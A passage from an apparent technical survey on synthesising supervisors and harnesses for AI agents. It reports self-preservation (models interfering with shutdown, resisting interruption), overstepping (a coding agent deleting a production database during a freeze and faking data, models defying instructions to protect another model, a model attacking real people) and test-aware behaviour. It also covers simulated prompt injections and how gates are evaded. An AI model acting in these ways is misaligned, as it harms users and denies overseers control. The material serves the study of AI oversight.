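Sometimes the error is in what the supervisor is allowed to restrict. Krook describes an attempt to repair a program that decides when an automated car may change lanes. Earlier verification had found several faults, one of which the developers struggled to correct by hand. Krook and others therefore synthesised a supervisor as a patch. The supervisor satisfied the formal requirements, but it restricted the values the program's inputs could take and left the fault in place.

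Krook traces the problem to the model. The model must in effect have treated the inputs as controllable, although in the car they come from outside the program, as a human's stop order would. The simplest version of the supervisor as a separate automaton had 700 states, too many to inspect by eye. The team found out what the supervisor did only because the software could also express it as conditions added to the original model.

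## A release freeze imposed on a language-model agent

Software teams sometimes freeze releases after a problem in production, and nothing new may go live until the freeze ends. For an agent that releases software, a freeze is much like an override because it comes from outside, at a time the agent does not choose, and forbids an action that was acceptable a moment earlier.

A freeze that exists only as an instruction to the agent gives little protection. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, described reports that a Replit coding agent had deleted a live database during a code freeze. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), adds that the agent ignored explicit instructions not to alter code.

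In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, Gu and Zhu model a release freeze that the harness enforces. This seems to be the closest published analogue of an override for a language-model agent. An incident, which no supervisor can prevent, can freeze releases in any state where they are not already frozen. This corresponds to override availability.

A freeze is milder than a shutdown. The agent may keep planning, testing and asking for reviews, and it can publish once the freeze ends. A freeze is also easier to enforce, because an agent that does nothing complies with it. The supervisor therefore only has to forbid events, whereas it may have to force a halt or an *undo*.

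### Petri nets

Gu and Zhu model the plant as a Petri net instead of an automaton. A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which represent events. (These tokens are unrelated to the units of text that a language model processes.) A transition can occur when each of its input places holds enough tokens. When it occurs, it removes those tokens and puts new ones in its output places. The state of the net is the number of tokens in each place.

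This suits permissions that an agent can use up. A human's approval puts a token in a place, and starting a rollout removes it. In the general version of the model, a token can also carry data, such as a cryptographic hash of the approved patch, which prevents the agent from using the approval for a different patch.

A Petri net can be far smaller than the automaton it represents. Giua and Seatzu (2015), in *Petri nets for the control of discrete event systems*, consider a production line with buffers between its workstations. For ten workstations and nine buffers that hold four parts each, their formulas give a net with 38 places and an automaton with two billion states.

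The engineer can enforce some requirements without searching through those states, by adding a single place called a monitor. In another example from Giua and Seatzu, several processes each go from idle to reading to writing, and only one may write at a time. The monitor starts with one token, which a process takes when it begins to write and returns when it finishes. If the supervisor cannot prevent a reading process from starting to write, the monitor must apply a step earlier, so that only one process at a time can leave the idle state.

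A monitor can also enforce the earlier rule of one approval per execution for any number of approvals. No finite automaton can do this in general, because it would have to keep count of an unlimited number of unused approvals. The freeze is harder to handle because an incident can at any moment make the condition that releases are not frozen false. For requirements of this kind, Gu and Zhu list the net's states and run the usual synthesis algorithm on them.

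### The release agent

The agent's net has 20 places and 18 transitions. The agent plans a patch, then runs tests and a security scan in either order. If the results are good, it asks a human for a review. If the human approves, the agent can start a rollout. Starting the rollout uses up the approval and a slot in the release schedule, and is possible only when releases are not frozen.

| Part of the run | Transitions | Can the supervisor refuse them? |
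|---|---|---|
| Preparation | *plan*, *fork*, *test*, *scan*, *join* | yes |
| Judgement of the checks | *ok*, *fail* | not in reality, but the first calculations assume so |
| Request for review | *request* | yes |
| Human review | *approve*, *reject* | not in reality, but the first calculations assume so |
| Rollout | *start*, *publish*, *publish while frozen*, *abort* | yes |
| Completion of the rollout | *finish*, *finish while frozen* | no, though three of the five versions assume so |
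| Freeze | *incident*, *thaw* | no |

The forbidden outcome is a release that goes live during a freeze. A run counts as finished when a release has gone live properly, the agent has aborted a rollout, or a failed check or rejected review has ended the task. These finishing outcomes serve as marked states.

A run is always at one of 16 positions, and at each position releases are either frozen or not, so the full net has 32 reachable states. The net is small enough that a reader can follow the synthesis algorithm by hand.

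### Five versions of the rollout

Gu and Zhu ran the algorithm on five versions of the net. In the first four, a rollout has a single phase, so a completed rollout is immediately live. In the table, "safe" counts the states left after the algorithm removes the forbidden states and any state from which uncontrollable events can lead to a forbidden one. "Safe and nonblocking" counts the states that also pass the test for reaching an end, and "reached" counts those that the supervised agent can enter.

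| Version | All states | Safe | Safe and nonblocking | Reached | Can the agent deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phase, freezes never end | 27 | 26 | 22 | 20 | no |
| The same, with *abort* | 28 | 27 | 25 | 20 | no |
| The same, with *abort* and *thaw* | 30 | 28 | 28 | 28 | yes |
| The same, with completion uncontrollable | 30 | 26 | 24 | 20 | no |
| Two phases, with completion uncontrollable | 32 | 30 | 30 | 30 | yes |

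If freezes never end, an agent that holds an approval during a freeze can never use it. A rollout in progress also gets stuck, because the supervisor must prevent it from completing. Since an incident can trigger a freeze at any time, the algorithm removes these two states and their unfrozen counterparts, four in all, so the agent never reaches a rollout.

Adding *abort* gives a rollout interrupted by a freeze a way to end, but doesn't help with an unused approval. Adding *thaw* solves that problem too, so the agent can now deploy, because it can wait for the freeze to end and then start the rollout.

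This result depends on falsely labelling completion as controllable, as if the supervisor could stop a rollout from completing once it has started. In the example, the deployment infrastructure completes the rollout without any further action from the agent. Gu and Zhu call a labelling honest if it marks completion as uncontrollable.

With the honest label, consider the string

$$\textit{start},\ \textit{incident},\ \textit{finish while frozen}$$

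The sequence ends with a release going live during a freeze, and the supervisor can refuse only the first of its three events, *start*. It therefore has to refuse *start* every time, even when there is no freeze. This is true of every safe supervisor, even one that isn't required to be nonblocking, so no safe supervisor permits a deployment. The write in the original shared record had the same problem.

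The *abort* transition does not help, because the supervisor can permit it but cannot make it happen before the rollout completes. If the harness could force *abort* before completion, the second condition of Reniers and Cai would let the algorithm keep the states in which a rollout is under way, and the agent could start a rollout. That would require an abort command that always takes effect before the deployment infrastructure finishes the rollout.

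### When the supervisor refuses a human's approval

Once the supervisor disables every *start*, an agent that holds an approval can never finish, so the algorithm removes the two states in which the agent holds one. To keep the agent out of those states, the computed supervisor disables *approve*, which is the human reviewer's decision. It still permits *reject*. Under this supervisor, a run can end only with a failed check or a rejected review.

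The algorithm could do this because all five versions label the reviewer's decision and the judgement of the checks as controllable. In a running harness, disabling *approve* would presumably mean not registering the reviewer's approval. The attempted repair of the lane-change program went wrong in a similar way, by restricting external inputs.

Gu and Zhu point out the problem and repeat the calculation with the review and the judgement labelled uncontrollable. The algorithm then removes almost everything. The order of removal given below follows from the net's structure.

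| States removed | Number | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| released during a freeze | 2 | forbidden |
| rollout under way | 2 | an incident and the completion may follow |
| approval held | 2 | the agent can never use it |
| review requested | 2 | the reviewer may approve |
| checks passed | 2 | the agent can only request a review |
| checks awaiting judgement | 2 | the judgement may be good |
| everything earlier | 12 | no remaining path leads to an end |

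Only six states remain, all of them states where a run ends. The initial state is not among them, so no safe nonblocking supervisor exists. A safe but blocking supervisor does exist, which lets the agent obtain its approval and then wait forever.

This answer is more useful than the supervisor that disables *approve*, which an engineer might install because it passes both tests. The engineer can also trace the order in which the algorithm removes states back to the uncontrollable completion.

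### A publishing step that the harness can refuse

Gu and Zhu fix the deployment mechanism by splitting the rollout into two phases. A completed rollout now waits in a staging area instead of going live at once, until the agent proposes *publish*, which the supervisor can refuse. If an incident occurs after *start*, the rollout may still complete, but it only reaches the staging area, and the supervisor refuses *publish* until the freeze ends.

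Even when the human decisions are uncontrollable, all 30 states outside the forbidden pair are now safe and can reach an end state. The supervisor disables only one transition that the net would allow, publishing during a freeze.

As with the shared record, the solution was to change the plant. This works only if publication is effectively instantaneous. If publication took an hour and an incident could occur during that hour, the same problem would arise one step later. The proof for the running system therefore relies on four assumptions about how faithfully the net tracks that system. Among other things, these assumptions exclude any outside event between the harness's permission and the publication.

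*Abort* is now a convenience, since a rollout caught by a freeze can wait in staging instead. Gu and Zhu's calculation of the least intrusive supervisor, which includes a penalty for repeated proposals, can therefore rule it out. With their illustrative rates for incidents and other events, about 0.6 per cent of runs under the maximally permissive supervisor end in an aborted rollout. If the designer penalises an abort more than about 6.3 times as heavily as a refusal, the supervisor with the lowest total penalty refuses *abort* altogether. The freeze still holds, but the system loses a means of discarding work. As with override availability, the engineer can prevent this by requiring that *abort* remain possible.

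Similar defects seem common in agent workflows. *Agentproof* (2026) presents a tool that extracts workflow graphs from four frameworks for building agents and checks them before deployment for dead ends and for sensitive actions without human review. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives results for 18 workflows, of which 27 per cent had structural defects and 55 per cent failed a policy that required human approval. Checking a graph of up to 5,000 nodes took less than a second.

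Such a check finds faults in an existing workflow, while synthesis also works out which earlier step to refuse. The difference matters for tools that enforce written rules while the agent runs, such as the one in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), which applies temporal rules to an agent's sequence of tool calls. Gu and Zhu note that existing tools of this kind do not use a supervisor synthesised to stay safe under uncontrollable outcomes. Suppose the only written rule is that the agent must not start a rollout during a freeze. In the one-phase plant, an agent could obey that rule and still have its release go live during a freeze, because the rollout's completion is not one of the agent's tool calls.

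### Simulated prompt injections

A prompt injection attack hides instructions in text the model reads, such as an issue description that tells the agent to deploy immediately. Gu and Zhu simulated such attacks on the release net, with a script in place of a language model. The script normally proposes the correct next step. An injection makes it propose *start* instead, with a probability that they varied from 0 to 0.5. Without an injection, the script proposes a legitimate action two steps too early with probability 0.15. They ran 10,000 episodes of at most 60 proposals at each setting.

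They compared three arrangements. In the first, the tools execute every proposal. The second adds a classifier that looks for malicious proposals and misses either 10 or 30 per cent of them. The third is the harness, which only checks proposals against the net and the supervisor and does not try to detect attacks.

Without the harness, about 15 per cent of episodes ended in an unauthorised deployment even when there were no injections. The script sometimes proposes *start* when it should request a review, and a classifier that looks for malicious instructions is not designed to catch this mistake. With the harness, no episode had an unauthorised deployment at any injection rate, and the script completed every task. The harness refused about 1.5 harmless but premature proposals per episode, in addition to the injected ones.

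The result is zero because *Start* needs an approval token, so it cannot occur without an approval, whatever the supervisor permits. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about the supervisor, and none about the freeze, because no incident occurs in it. A better test for an override would inject "publish now" while a staged release is frozen, since the net allows that transition and only the supervisor blocks it. Gu and Zhu explain this case, but their script never attempts it.

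The results also don't show how often a real model would follow an injected instruction, or what it would do after a refusal. The script moves on to the next step, while a model might abandon the task. *Soteria* (2026), a system that blocks tool calls not available in the current state of a plan, provides a more encouraging example. In one recorded run, a language model tried to skip a required check. The system blocked the call and returned an error that listed the available actions, and the model corrected itself. This is a single run, and the list may have helped. Gu and Zhu's harness can give the agent a similar list of what the net allows without revealing what the supervisor would refuse.

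Even a perfect result would not rule out some attacks. If an injection leads the agent to put a backdoor in the patch, and the tests and the human reviewer miss it, the harness will allow the release. The harness controls which actions occur, in what order and how often, but relies on other checks to examine their content.

### Earlier work on supervising agent programs

The idea of computing a maximally permissive supervisor for an agent predates language-model agents. *On Supervising Agents in Situation-Determined ConGolog* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Muise, 2012) applied Ramadge and Wonham's theory to agents written in ConGolog, a logic-based programming language. A ConGolog program can leave choices open, such as which object to use next, and the supervisor restricts those choices. The paper's introductory example is a babysitter who cannot keep a child from getting muddy if the child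 goes out after rain, and so may have to keep the child indoors.

In a more formal example, an agent picks up an object, uses it any number of times, repairs it if it breaks, and eventually discards it. The requirement is that no object break more than once. If breaking is uncontrollable, the maximally permissive supervisor lets the agent use an object freely until the first break, and after the repair permits only *discard*. The requirement can also be relaxed so that it no longer restricts uncontrollable actions. The relaxed supervisor then restricts nothing, because the requirement applied only to breaking.

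De Giacomo and colleagues prove that a unique maximally permissive supervisor always exists. This is consistent with the result for the one-phase rollout because they count a supervisor under which the agent can do nothing. In one of their examples, the agent must begin with an action that an uncontrollable violation may follow, so the only solution is to block everything. Gu and Zhu would say that no safe nonblocking supervisor exists in that example.

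Their theory is more general in two ways. First, it lets an action be controllable in some situations and uncontrollable in others. For example, a rollout could be controllable while the deployment service still accepts a cancellation, and uncontrollable afterwards. This freedom needs care when the action is an override, because a modeler could label *stop* uncontrollable only where that was convenient.

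The theory also covers agents with infinitely many states, for example because they may handle any number of objects. A table generally can't be computed in advance for such agents, so De Giacomo and colleagues' supervisor makes each decision while the agent runs. Before permitting a controllable action, it checks every sequence of uncontrollable actions that could follow, and refuses the action if any sequence would violate the requirement. There may be infinitely many sequences to check, whereas Gu and Zhu's harness only has to look up the current state because its net is finite.

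The 2012 theory starts from a program that describes everything the agent might do, and nobody has such a program for a language model. Gu and Zhu avoid needing one by modelling what the tools and the workflow allow, and letting the language model propose anything. Their net still has to describe each tool in enough detail, as the one-phase rollout shows. An engineer who modelled deployment as a single action might reasonably label it controllable, because the harness can refuse it, and would miss that an incident can occur partway through. In *Hierarchical agent supervision*, Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lesperance study models in which one high-level action stands for many smaller steps, and set out constraints that the high-level action's label must satisfy to be faithful to those steps.

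## Where learned policies leave the theory's assumptions

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that is acquired through training rather than written by an engineer or synthesised from a plant model. The release agent's language model is such a policy, but it only proposes actions, which a synthesised supervisor admits or refuses. Without a harness, the policy itself is the supervisor, because nothing else keeps the agent from taking an action.

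The theory gives no guarantee for a policy in that position unless somebody checks the policy against a model of the plant. This is easy for a small policy. If it picks one fixed action in each state of the shared record, a program can follow those actions and every possible *stop* through the transition table and check whether the agent ever reaches X (corrupted).

A language model takes text as input, so there is no finite list of situations to check. It also gives every possible output some probability, unless the surrounding software excludes the unlikely ones. In the theory's terms, a model that could produce any action after any history is a supervisor that permits every event, so its supervised language is all of $L(G)$, including the disastrous strings. Training can make those strings very rare, but controllability and nonblocking depend on which strings are possible, not on how often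 they occur.

### From the plant model to the running system

If the policy only proposes actions, safety can hold no matter what it proposes. In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, Gu and Zhu prove this for their Petri net and then determine what is needed for the result to hold in the running system, which includes the language model, the harness, the tools and the services the tools reach. A concrete state of that system contains every file, credential and message. The net's state, called its marking, contains only the facts the rules need, such as whether an approval is available. A relation links each concrete state to the marking that describes it.

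Four assumptions make this link reliable, and the fourth has two parts. Gu and Zhu show, for each entry in the table, how a system that violates it can become unsafe.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A1, initial correspondence | The net's first marking describes the system's actual starting state | The net starts with an approval that no human gave |
| A2, step simulation | After each step, the marking still describes the concrete state | The interface maps a call that deletes the production database to the event for the staging database |
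| A3, safety reflection | A concrete state is safe if its marking is not forbidden | The list of forbidden markings omits a leaked credential |
| A4(a), complete mediation of actions | Every consequential action that the agent causes passes through the harness | The agent calls the deployment service directly from a shell |
| A4(b), complete mediation of events | The harness records every external event | An incident freezes releases, but nobody tells the harness, which then admits a release |

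Let $X_{\text{safe}}$ be the set of concrete states in which no unauthorised action has taken place, and let $x_k$ be the state after $k$ steps. The theorem is that if all four assumptions hold and the supervisor is safe on the net, then

$$x_k \in X_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{for every } k$$

The proof is by induction. By A1, the first concrete state and the first marking match. By A4, each later step is an action the harness admitted, an external event it recorded, or an internal step such as reasoning or drafting. A2 preserves the match in all three cases. The marking also stays reachable in the supervised net, since the supervisor permitted the action or could not have forbidden the event. A safe supervisor never lets the net reach a forbidden marking, so by A3 the concrete state is safe. The proof does not use any facts about the policy's training, its goals or the text it has read.

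Assumptions A1 and A3 depend on careful modelling. Sandboxing and a trusted broker, which holds the credentials the tools need, secure A4(a). A2 depends on the interface that translates proposals into events, and Gu and Zhu consider this interface the most error-prone part in practice. A2 also requires the harness to process actions and events one at a time, even when several agents make proposals at once.

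No sandbox can secure A4(b), because the events come from outside. The harness receives the result of a tool call because it made the call. Gu and Zhu also suggest letting human decisions take effect only through an authenticated interface of the harness, so that it cannot miss them. This is enough for approvals, because the agent merely waits if an approval is lost, but it carries on if a stop is lost. The event *stop* in the net must therefore mean that the signal has arrived at the harness, and the proof does not cover the signal's transmission from the human to the harness.

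The harness can detect a mismatch when it observes an event that is impossible in the current marking. It then stops admitting actions and calls a human. But it can't react to an event that never reaches it, and it can't detect that an incident report is late, because the net also allows an incident at that point. Gu and Zhu therefore suggest that the harness check the status of the freeze's source before admitting a release. A harness could check for a stop order in the same way before every consequential action.

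The theorem covers safety but not nonblocking. By A2, every step of the running system has a counterpart in the net, but the net may also contain steps the system cannot take, such as a way to finish that relies on a tool that is out of service. Gu and Zhu show that if the agent proposes every permitted action with positive probability, and every possible external event also has positive probability, then a run ends with probability one exactly when the supervised net is nonblocking. A trained policy that never proposes *undo* fails the first condition, and the repaired record can then stay in state R (interrupted) forever, even though the supervisor permits *undo*.

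### Rules that a gate can enforce

The harness leaves questions of content to a validator, which Gu and Zhu do not analyse. Ray (2026) studies such checks in general in *What Can Be Enforced?*. In this paper, a gate is a program that allows or blocks each proposed action before it takes effect, and sometimes substitutes another. Ray's example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money under three rules. It must not email personal information to anyone outside an approved list, must not transfer more than a fixed amount per day to any recipient, and must send nothing after the user revokes its access.

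The rule about revoked access closely resembles an override. A program can check it with certainty because it only has to detect whether the revocation has arrived. A program can also check the daily limit. The rule about personal information depends on a judgement about what a text contains, and that judgement can be wrong.

Suppose first that the gate always has the correct facts. Ray proves that it can then enforce a rule without ever blocking a compliant agent if and only if two conditions hold. The rule must be a safety property (every violation shows up after finitely many actions) that at least one behaviour satisfies. The gate's memory must be able to recognise the histories that are still acceptable.

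The requirement that a confirmation eventually follow every payment fails the first condition. The gate cannot take back a payment it has allowed if no confirmation ever comes, and if it blocks the payment, it blocks an agent that would have confirmed. A monitor that can delay actions could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but a gate in front of an irreversible action has to decide at once. The requirement "after a stop, eventually *undo*" has the same form, so a gate alone cannot enforce it.

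Unlike a synthesised supervisor, Ray's gate is modelled with no uncontrollable events, because every action in the model passes through it. In the original shared record, the string *begin, write, written* breaks no rule, so a gate that never blocks a compliant agent must allow the *write* that the synthesised supervisor forbids.

When a rule depends on a fallible judge, the gate trades missed violations against harmless actions that it blocks by mistake. For a given amount of information about each action, there is a lowest possible rate of mistaken blocks at each miss rate, and no combination of judges that use the same information can beat it. Misses also add up over a run. Suppose each of $H$ steps is independently a violation with probability $q$, and the judge misses a violation with probability $\beta$. At least one violation then gets through with probability

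$$1 - (1 - q\beta)^H$$

If each of 20 steps independently has a 10 per cent chance of being a violation, and each violation has a 5 per cent chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one violation is about 9.5 per cent. It rises to about 64 per cent if an attacker makes every step a violation.

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions, 35 of which were an attacker's goals. When Ray calibrated the judges to miss at most 5 per cent of violations, all of them had to block everything. At a target of 10 per cent, a gate using Gemma-2-9B missed 1 per cent of violations but blocked 78 per cent of the harmless instructions. Adding one fixed 16-token phrase to the text the judges read raised the miss rate of eight of eleven judges by 20 to 60 percentage points.

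A test on fixed texts also cannot show what an agent does after a block, so Ray ran a small language-model agent through 949 episodes, with and without a gate. Attacks succeeded in 45 episodes without a gate and in 4 with the stricter of two gates, which blocked 78 per cent of the agent's calls. The share of tasks completed fell from 25 to 18 per cent. In a separate comparison of 389 matched pairs of runs, the stricter gate prevented 34 attacks, but 5 others succeeded only with the gate in place. The more lenient gate prevented 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only with that gate in place. Blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next, so a gate with a fallible judge can lead to a harmful action that would not otherwise have happened.

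A rule about a stop, such as "no *write* after *stop*", should therefore depend only on facts that the harness records, not on a judge's interpretation of whether the human meant it. The language for writing rules also needs limits. Ray proves that if rules may use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero, no program can always determine whether a rule will ever block anything. The question is decidable for a more restricted language in which counters can only increase and can only be compared with fixed limits. This language can still express daily transfer limits and revoked access.

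### What training does with interruptions

When a trained policy controls an agent without a harness, the agent's response to an override depends on what it encountered in training. An agent that loses reward when it is shut down may learn to prevent shutdown, which is the incentive problem described earlier. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments for reinforcement learning, includes a test for this problem. In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong proposed a remedy called safe interruptibility, which requires that interruptions during training give the agent no reason to avoid or seek them.

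*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates the definition of safe interruptibility. An operator makes any policy interruptible by replacing its actions during an interruption. The definition therefore takes the halt as given and concerns what the agent learns from being interrupted. The learning is safely interruptible if the agent ends up with a policy that would be optimal if it were never interrupted again.

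Whether this holds depends on the learning algorithm. Without the availability requirement, the agent in the repaired record can choose *write* or *detour* in state 1. Suppose the reward is 1 for a finished write, 0.9 for a detour, and 0 for an interrupted write. During a write, the agent chooses between finishing and undoing, but in half of all writes a human makes it undo.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate the value $Q(x, a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $x$. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

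$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \max_b Q(x', b) \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + Q(x', a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $x'$ is the next state, and $a'$ is the action that the agent actually takes there. In both algorithms, the value of finishing a write approaches 1 and the value of undoing approaches 0. Q-learning uses the larger of the two values, so its estimate for *write* is 1, and the learned policy chooses *write* over the detour. Sarsa uses the value of the action actually taken, which was an undo half of the time, so its estimate for *write* is 0.5, and the learned policy takes the detour, where nobody can interrupt the agent.

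*AI Safety Gridworlds* classes Q-learning as safely interruptible and Sarsa as not, although a simple modification can sometimes fix Sarsa, such as using the action the agent's own policy would have chosen instead of the one the human imposed. Policy gradient, which adjusts a policy directly towards actions that earned more reward, has the same weakness as Sarsa. Developers often train language models with variants of policy gradient, so interrupting a model during such training could teach it to avoid interruption.

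Even a Q-learning agent must sometimes go uninterrupted, because if the human interrupted every write, the agent would never learn the value of finishing one. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let interruptions become nearly certain only gradually. When several agents learn at once, interrupting one also changes what the others experience. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows that agents that learn independently can cope with this if they can detect interruptions and discard the affected experience.

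The result for Q-learning also depends on how the training software records an interruption. In the example, the human changes the agent's action from finishing to undoing. If the software instead recorded the interruption as supervisory control theory models *stop*, as a plant event that may occur after the agent has chosen to finish, Q-learning would learn that finishing succeeds only half the time. It would then assign *write* a value of 0.5 and choose the detour, as Sarsa does. A training system that copies the plant model directly can therefore teach an agent to avoid the override.

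Safe interruptibility is also a weaker guarantee than a theorem about a supervisor. It applies to the policy reached after long training, provided exploration meets certain conditions, and does not constrain the agent while it is learning.

### Shutdown tests on language models

Evidence on how existing language models respond to shutdown comes mostly from experiments. Palisade Research reported the best-known one in September 2025. A model works on a short series of arithmetic problems in an isolated test environment, with instructions to submit all the answers at the end. Partway through, it receives a message that the machine will shut down when the model asks for the next problem. The model can allow the shutdown and leave the task unfinished, or interfere. In one version, the model's standing instructions also tell it to allow the shutdown even if the task is incomplete.

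BlueDot published a small replication from a one-week project in December 2025. It used o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, with that instruction in place.

| Experiment with o4-mini | Runs | Runs with interference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade Research | 1,000 | 23.4% | 20.9–26.1% |
| BlueDot, same instructions | 100 | about 15% | 8–22% |
| BlueDot, clarified instructions | 100 | 0% | – |

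BlueDot attributes the lower rate in its replication to the smaller sample, although the confidence intervals overlap only slightly. The clarified instructions, which state that allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else, came from researchers at Google DeepMind. They had argued that the original instructions were ambiguous because the model was told both to finish the task and to allow the shutdown. On this view, the model interfered because it was confused about priorities, not because it had a drive for self-preservation. The replication supports that reading for this model and this test. Its author notes that interference might return under more pressure or with a different shutdown mechanism. Seeing no interference in 100 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

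Ambiguous instructions may explain why a model resists shutdown, but the resistance can still be harmful. Almost any task gives an agent a reason to keep running, as the incentive theorems predict, and a model that acts on this reason whenever its instructions don't clearly rule it out will do so in many deployments. However, if a model reliably obeys an explicit order of priority, a developer can supply one. The dispute therefore depends largely on how reliably models follow such instructions. *The Law of Stop* cites Palisade's finding that most models became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and is supposed to take priority over the user's messages. *The Law of Stop* concludes that a model still treats an instruction as one consideration among others.

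Later experiments instead gave a model a task that would shut down another model. Fortune (2026) reported on a working paper from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz that tested seven models this way, including GPT 5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. All seven defied their instructions in order to protect the other model. If an operator's stop order has to pass through a second AI agent, that agent is part of the plant, and relaying the order is another event that may not happen, so the stop is not reliably available.

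*ShutdownMod* (2026) turns recordings of agents at work into shutdown tests by inserting a shutdown request into the recorded task and observing how the agent responds. Developers can build these tests from any recording, so they need not reuse published scenarios that a model may have seen in training. The request carries a digital signature that the agent can check, which removes one source of ambiguity, since an agent may have good reason to ignore an unverified order to stop. Even so, the reasons agents gave for carrying on included the priority of the task and doubts about the request's authority.

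In this test the agent checks the signature and then decides whether to halt, so *halt* is an event the agent can withhold. A harness could check the same signature and refuse all further actions, leaving the agent nothing to decide. *The Law of Stop* points out that a model asked to send an email only produces a request, which a conventional program with access to the account must execute. An operator can halt that program by revoking a credential or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces.

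### Tests that the model may recognise

Even perfect compliance in a test is weak evidence about an agent that behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model complies with a shutdown request in all of 1,000 test runs. If its behaviour does not depend on whether it suspects a test, its true rate of non-compliance is probably below 0.3 per cent. Now suppose it always complies when it suspects a test, and it does so in 900 of the runs. Only the other 100 runs show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and they are compatible with a non-compliance rate of up to about 3 per cent.

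According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, investigators at the AI company Anthropic looked for signs inside its model Claude Mythos 5.2 that it was treating the situation as a test. They linked such signs to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the audited transcripts, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three other recent models. But cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct a measured compliance rate for this effect.

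Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour, so a failed shutdown test is stronger evidence against a model than a passed one is in its favour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in July 2026, when the earlier model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the evaluation it was in. In simulated repetitions, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper therefore recommends treating undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

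A synthesised supervisor avoids this problem because its decisions depend only on the plant's history and the proposed action, so it refuses *detour* whether or not the model suspects a test. Oversight that relies on understanding the model is becoming harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an article by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several properties that let a monitor catch an agent. In the technical report behind the article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

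### Shields around a trained policy

A shield masks a learned policy's unsafe actions or replaces them with safe ones. It is computed from a finite model of the plant, and its guarantees come from that model. Ray traces the idea to Bloem and colleagues in 2015 and Alshiekh and colleagues in 2018, and notes that Jansen and colleagues extended it in 2020 to plants with random behaviour.

A shield that masks actions works like a supervisor. For a policy that must choose an action at every time step, such as one that controls a robot, masking can also force a particular action. If *undo* is the only action left in state R, the policy must take it. A language model may propose nothing, so a shield around it must be able to act without a proposal.

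Engineers can also use a shield during training, so that the agent can learn not to corrupt records without first corrupting one. But when a shield replaces an action, it does what the human did in the interruption example, and Sarsa and Q-learning respond differently. Sarsa learns to avoid states where the shield often intervenes. That may be desirable when the shield is preventing an accident, but if the shield is carrying out a human's stop order, the agent is learning to avoid the override. A shield computed with override availability as a requirement rules out states where the stop order cannot arrive.

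The guarantee also depends on how the shield predicts future states. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) describes a language model that sets purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Before each change takes effect, a gate copies the state of the column, simulates the next 30 minutes under the new targets and checks nine safety constraints. If the simulation violates one, the gate keeps the last targets it accepted. In one operating condition, the gate reduced the worst control error from 11.46 to 0.774.

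The simulation assumes that the disturbance to the column's feed will not change, so it tests only one future, whereas synthesis covers every possible uncontrollable event. The check would miss a stop order in the tenth minute or a new disturbance. Rosenthal also found that 534 of the gate's 590 interventions occurred because the required purity lay exactly on a safety limit. The gate could make an operating condition unusable even though the agent behaved well there. Nonblocking synthesis checks for such conflicts before the system runs.

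Other systems offer measured rates of protection. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) put a separate layer between a robot's decision-making and its actions, with checks, monitoring, recovery and a human override. Over 1,000 simulated trials, the layer intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during a task, it reduced the share of cases in which the robot continued unsafely from 100 to 22.2 per cent. The layer can deal with situations that nobody has modelled exactly, but it does not prevent every unsafe action, and the rates may differ outside the simulation.

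### Learning to search for a supervisor

Learning can also help compute a supervisor without taking part in the supervisor's decisions. On-the-fly synthesis avoids building every state of a large plant. It starts from the initial state, explores one transition at a time, and classifies states as winning or losing as soon as it has explored enough. If it explores the right transitions first, it may find a controller after building only a small part of the plant.

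*Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts* (Ubukata, Wang et al., 2026) uses learned policies to choose which transition to explore next. During training, the policy loses one point for each exploration step, so it learns to reach a solution quickly. The policy only orders the search, and the synthesis algorithm still decides whether a state is acceptable. A bad choice slows synthesis but does not make the controller unsafe. An override that the engineer has labelled uncontrollable also stays uncontrollable, whatever the search order.

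The test problem is to keep aircraft from colliding as they wait to land, for different numbers of aircraft and altitude levels. Sixty policies were trained on small cases with two or three aircraft and up to three levels, then tested on a grid of 225 cases with up to 15 of each. A case counted as solved if the search found a nonblocking controller within 10,000 steps. Each policy did well only in a narrow range around its training cases. Combining the choices of several policies solved a substantially larger range of cases than any single policy did.

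Learned policies thus generalise unevenly here too, but in this use the engineer can see when one has failed, because the search returns no controller. A search that runs out of steps does not prove that no controller exists, so the engineer can give it more steps, try another policy or go back to the ordinary algorithm.
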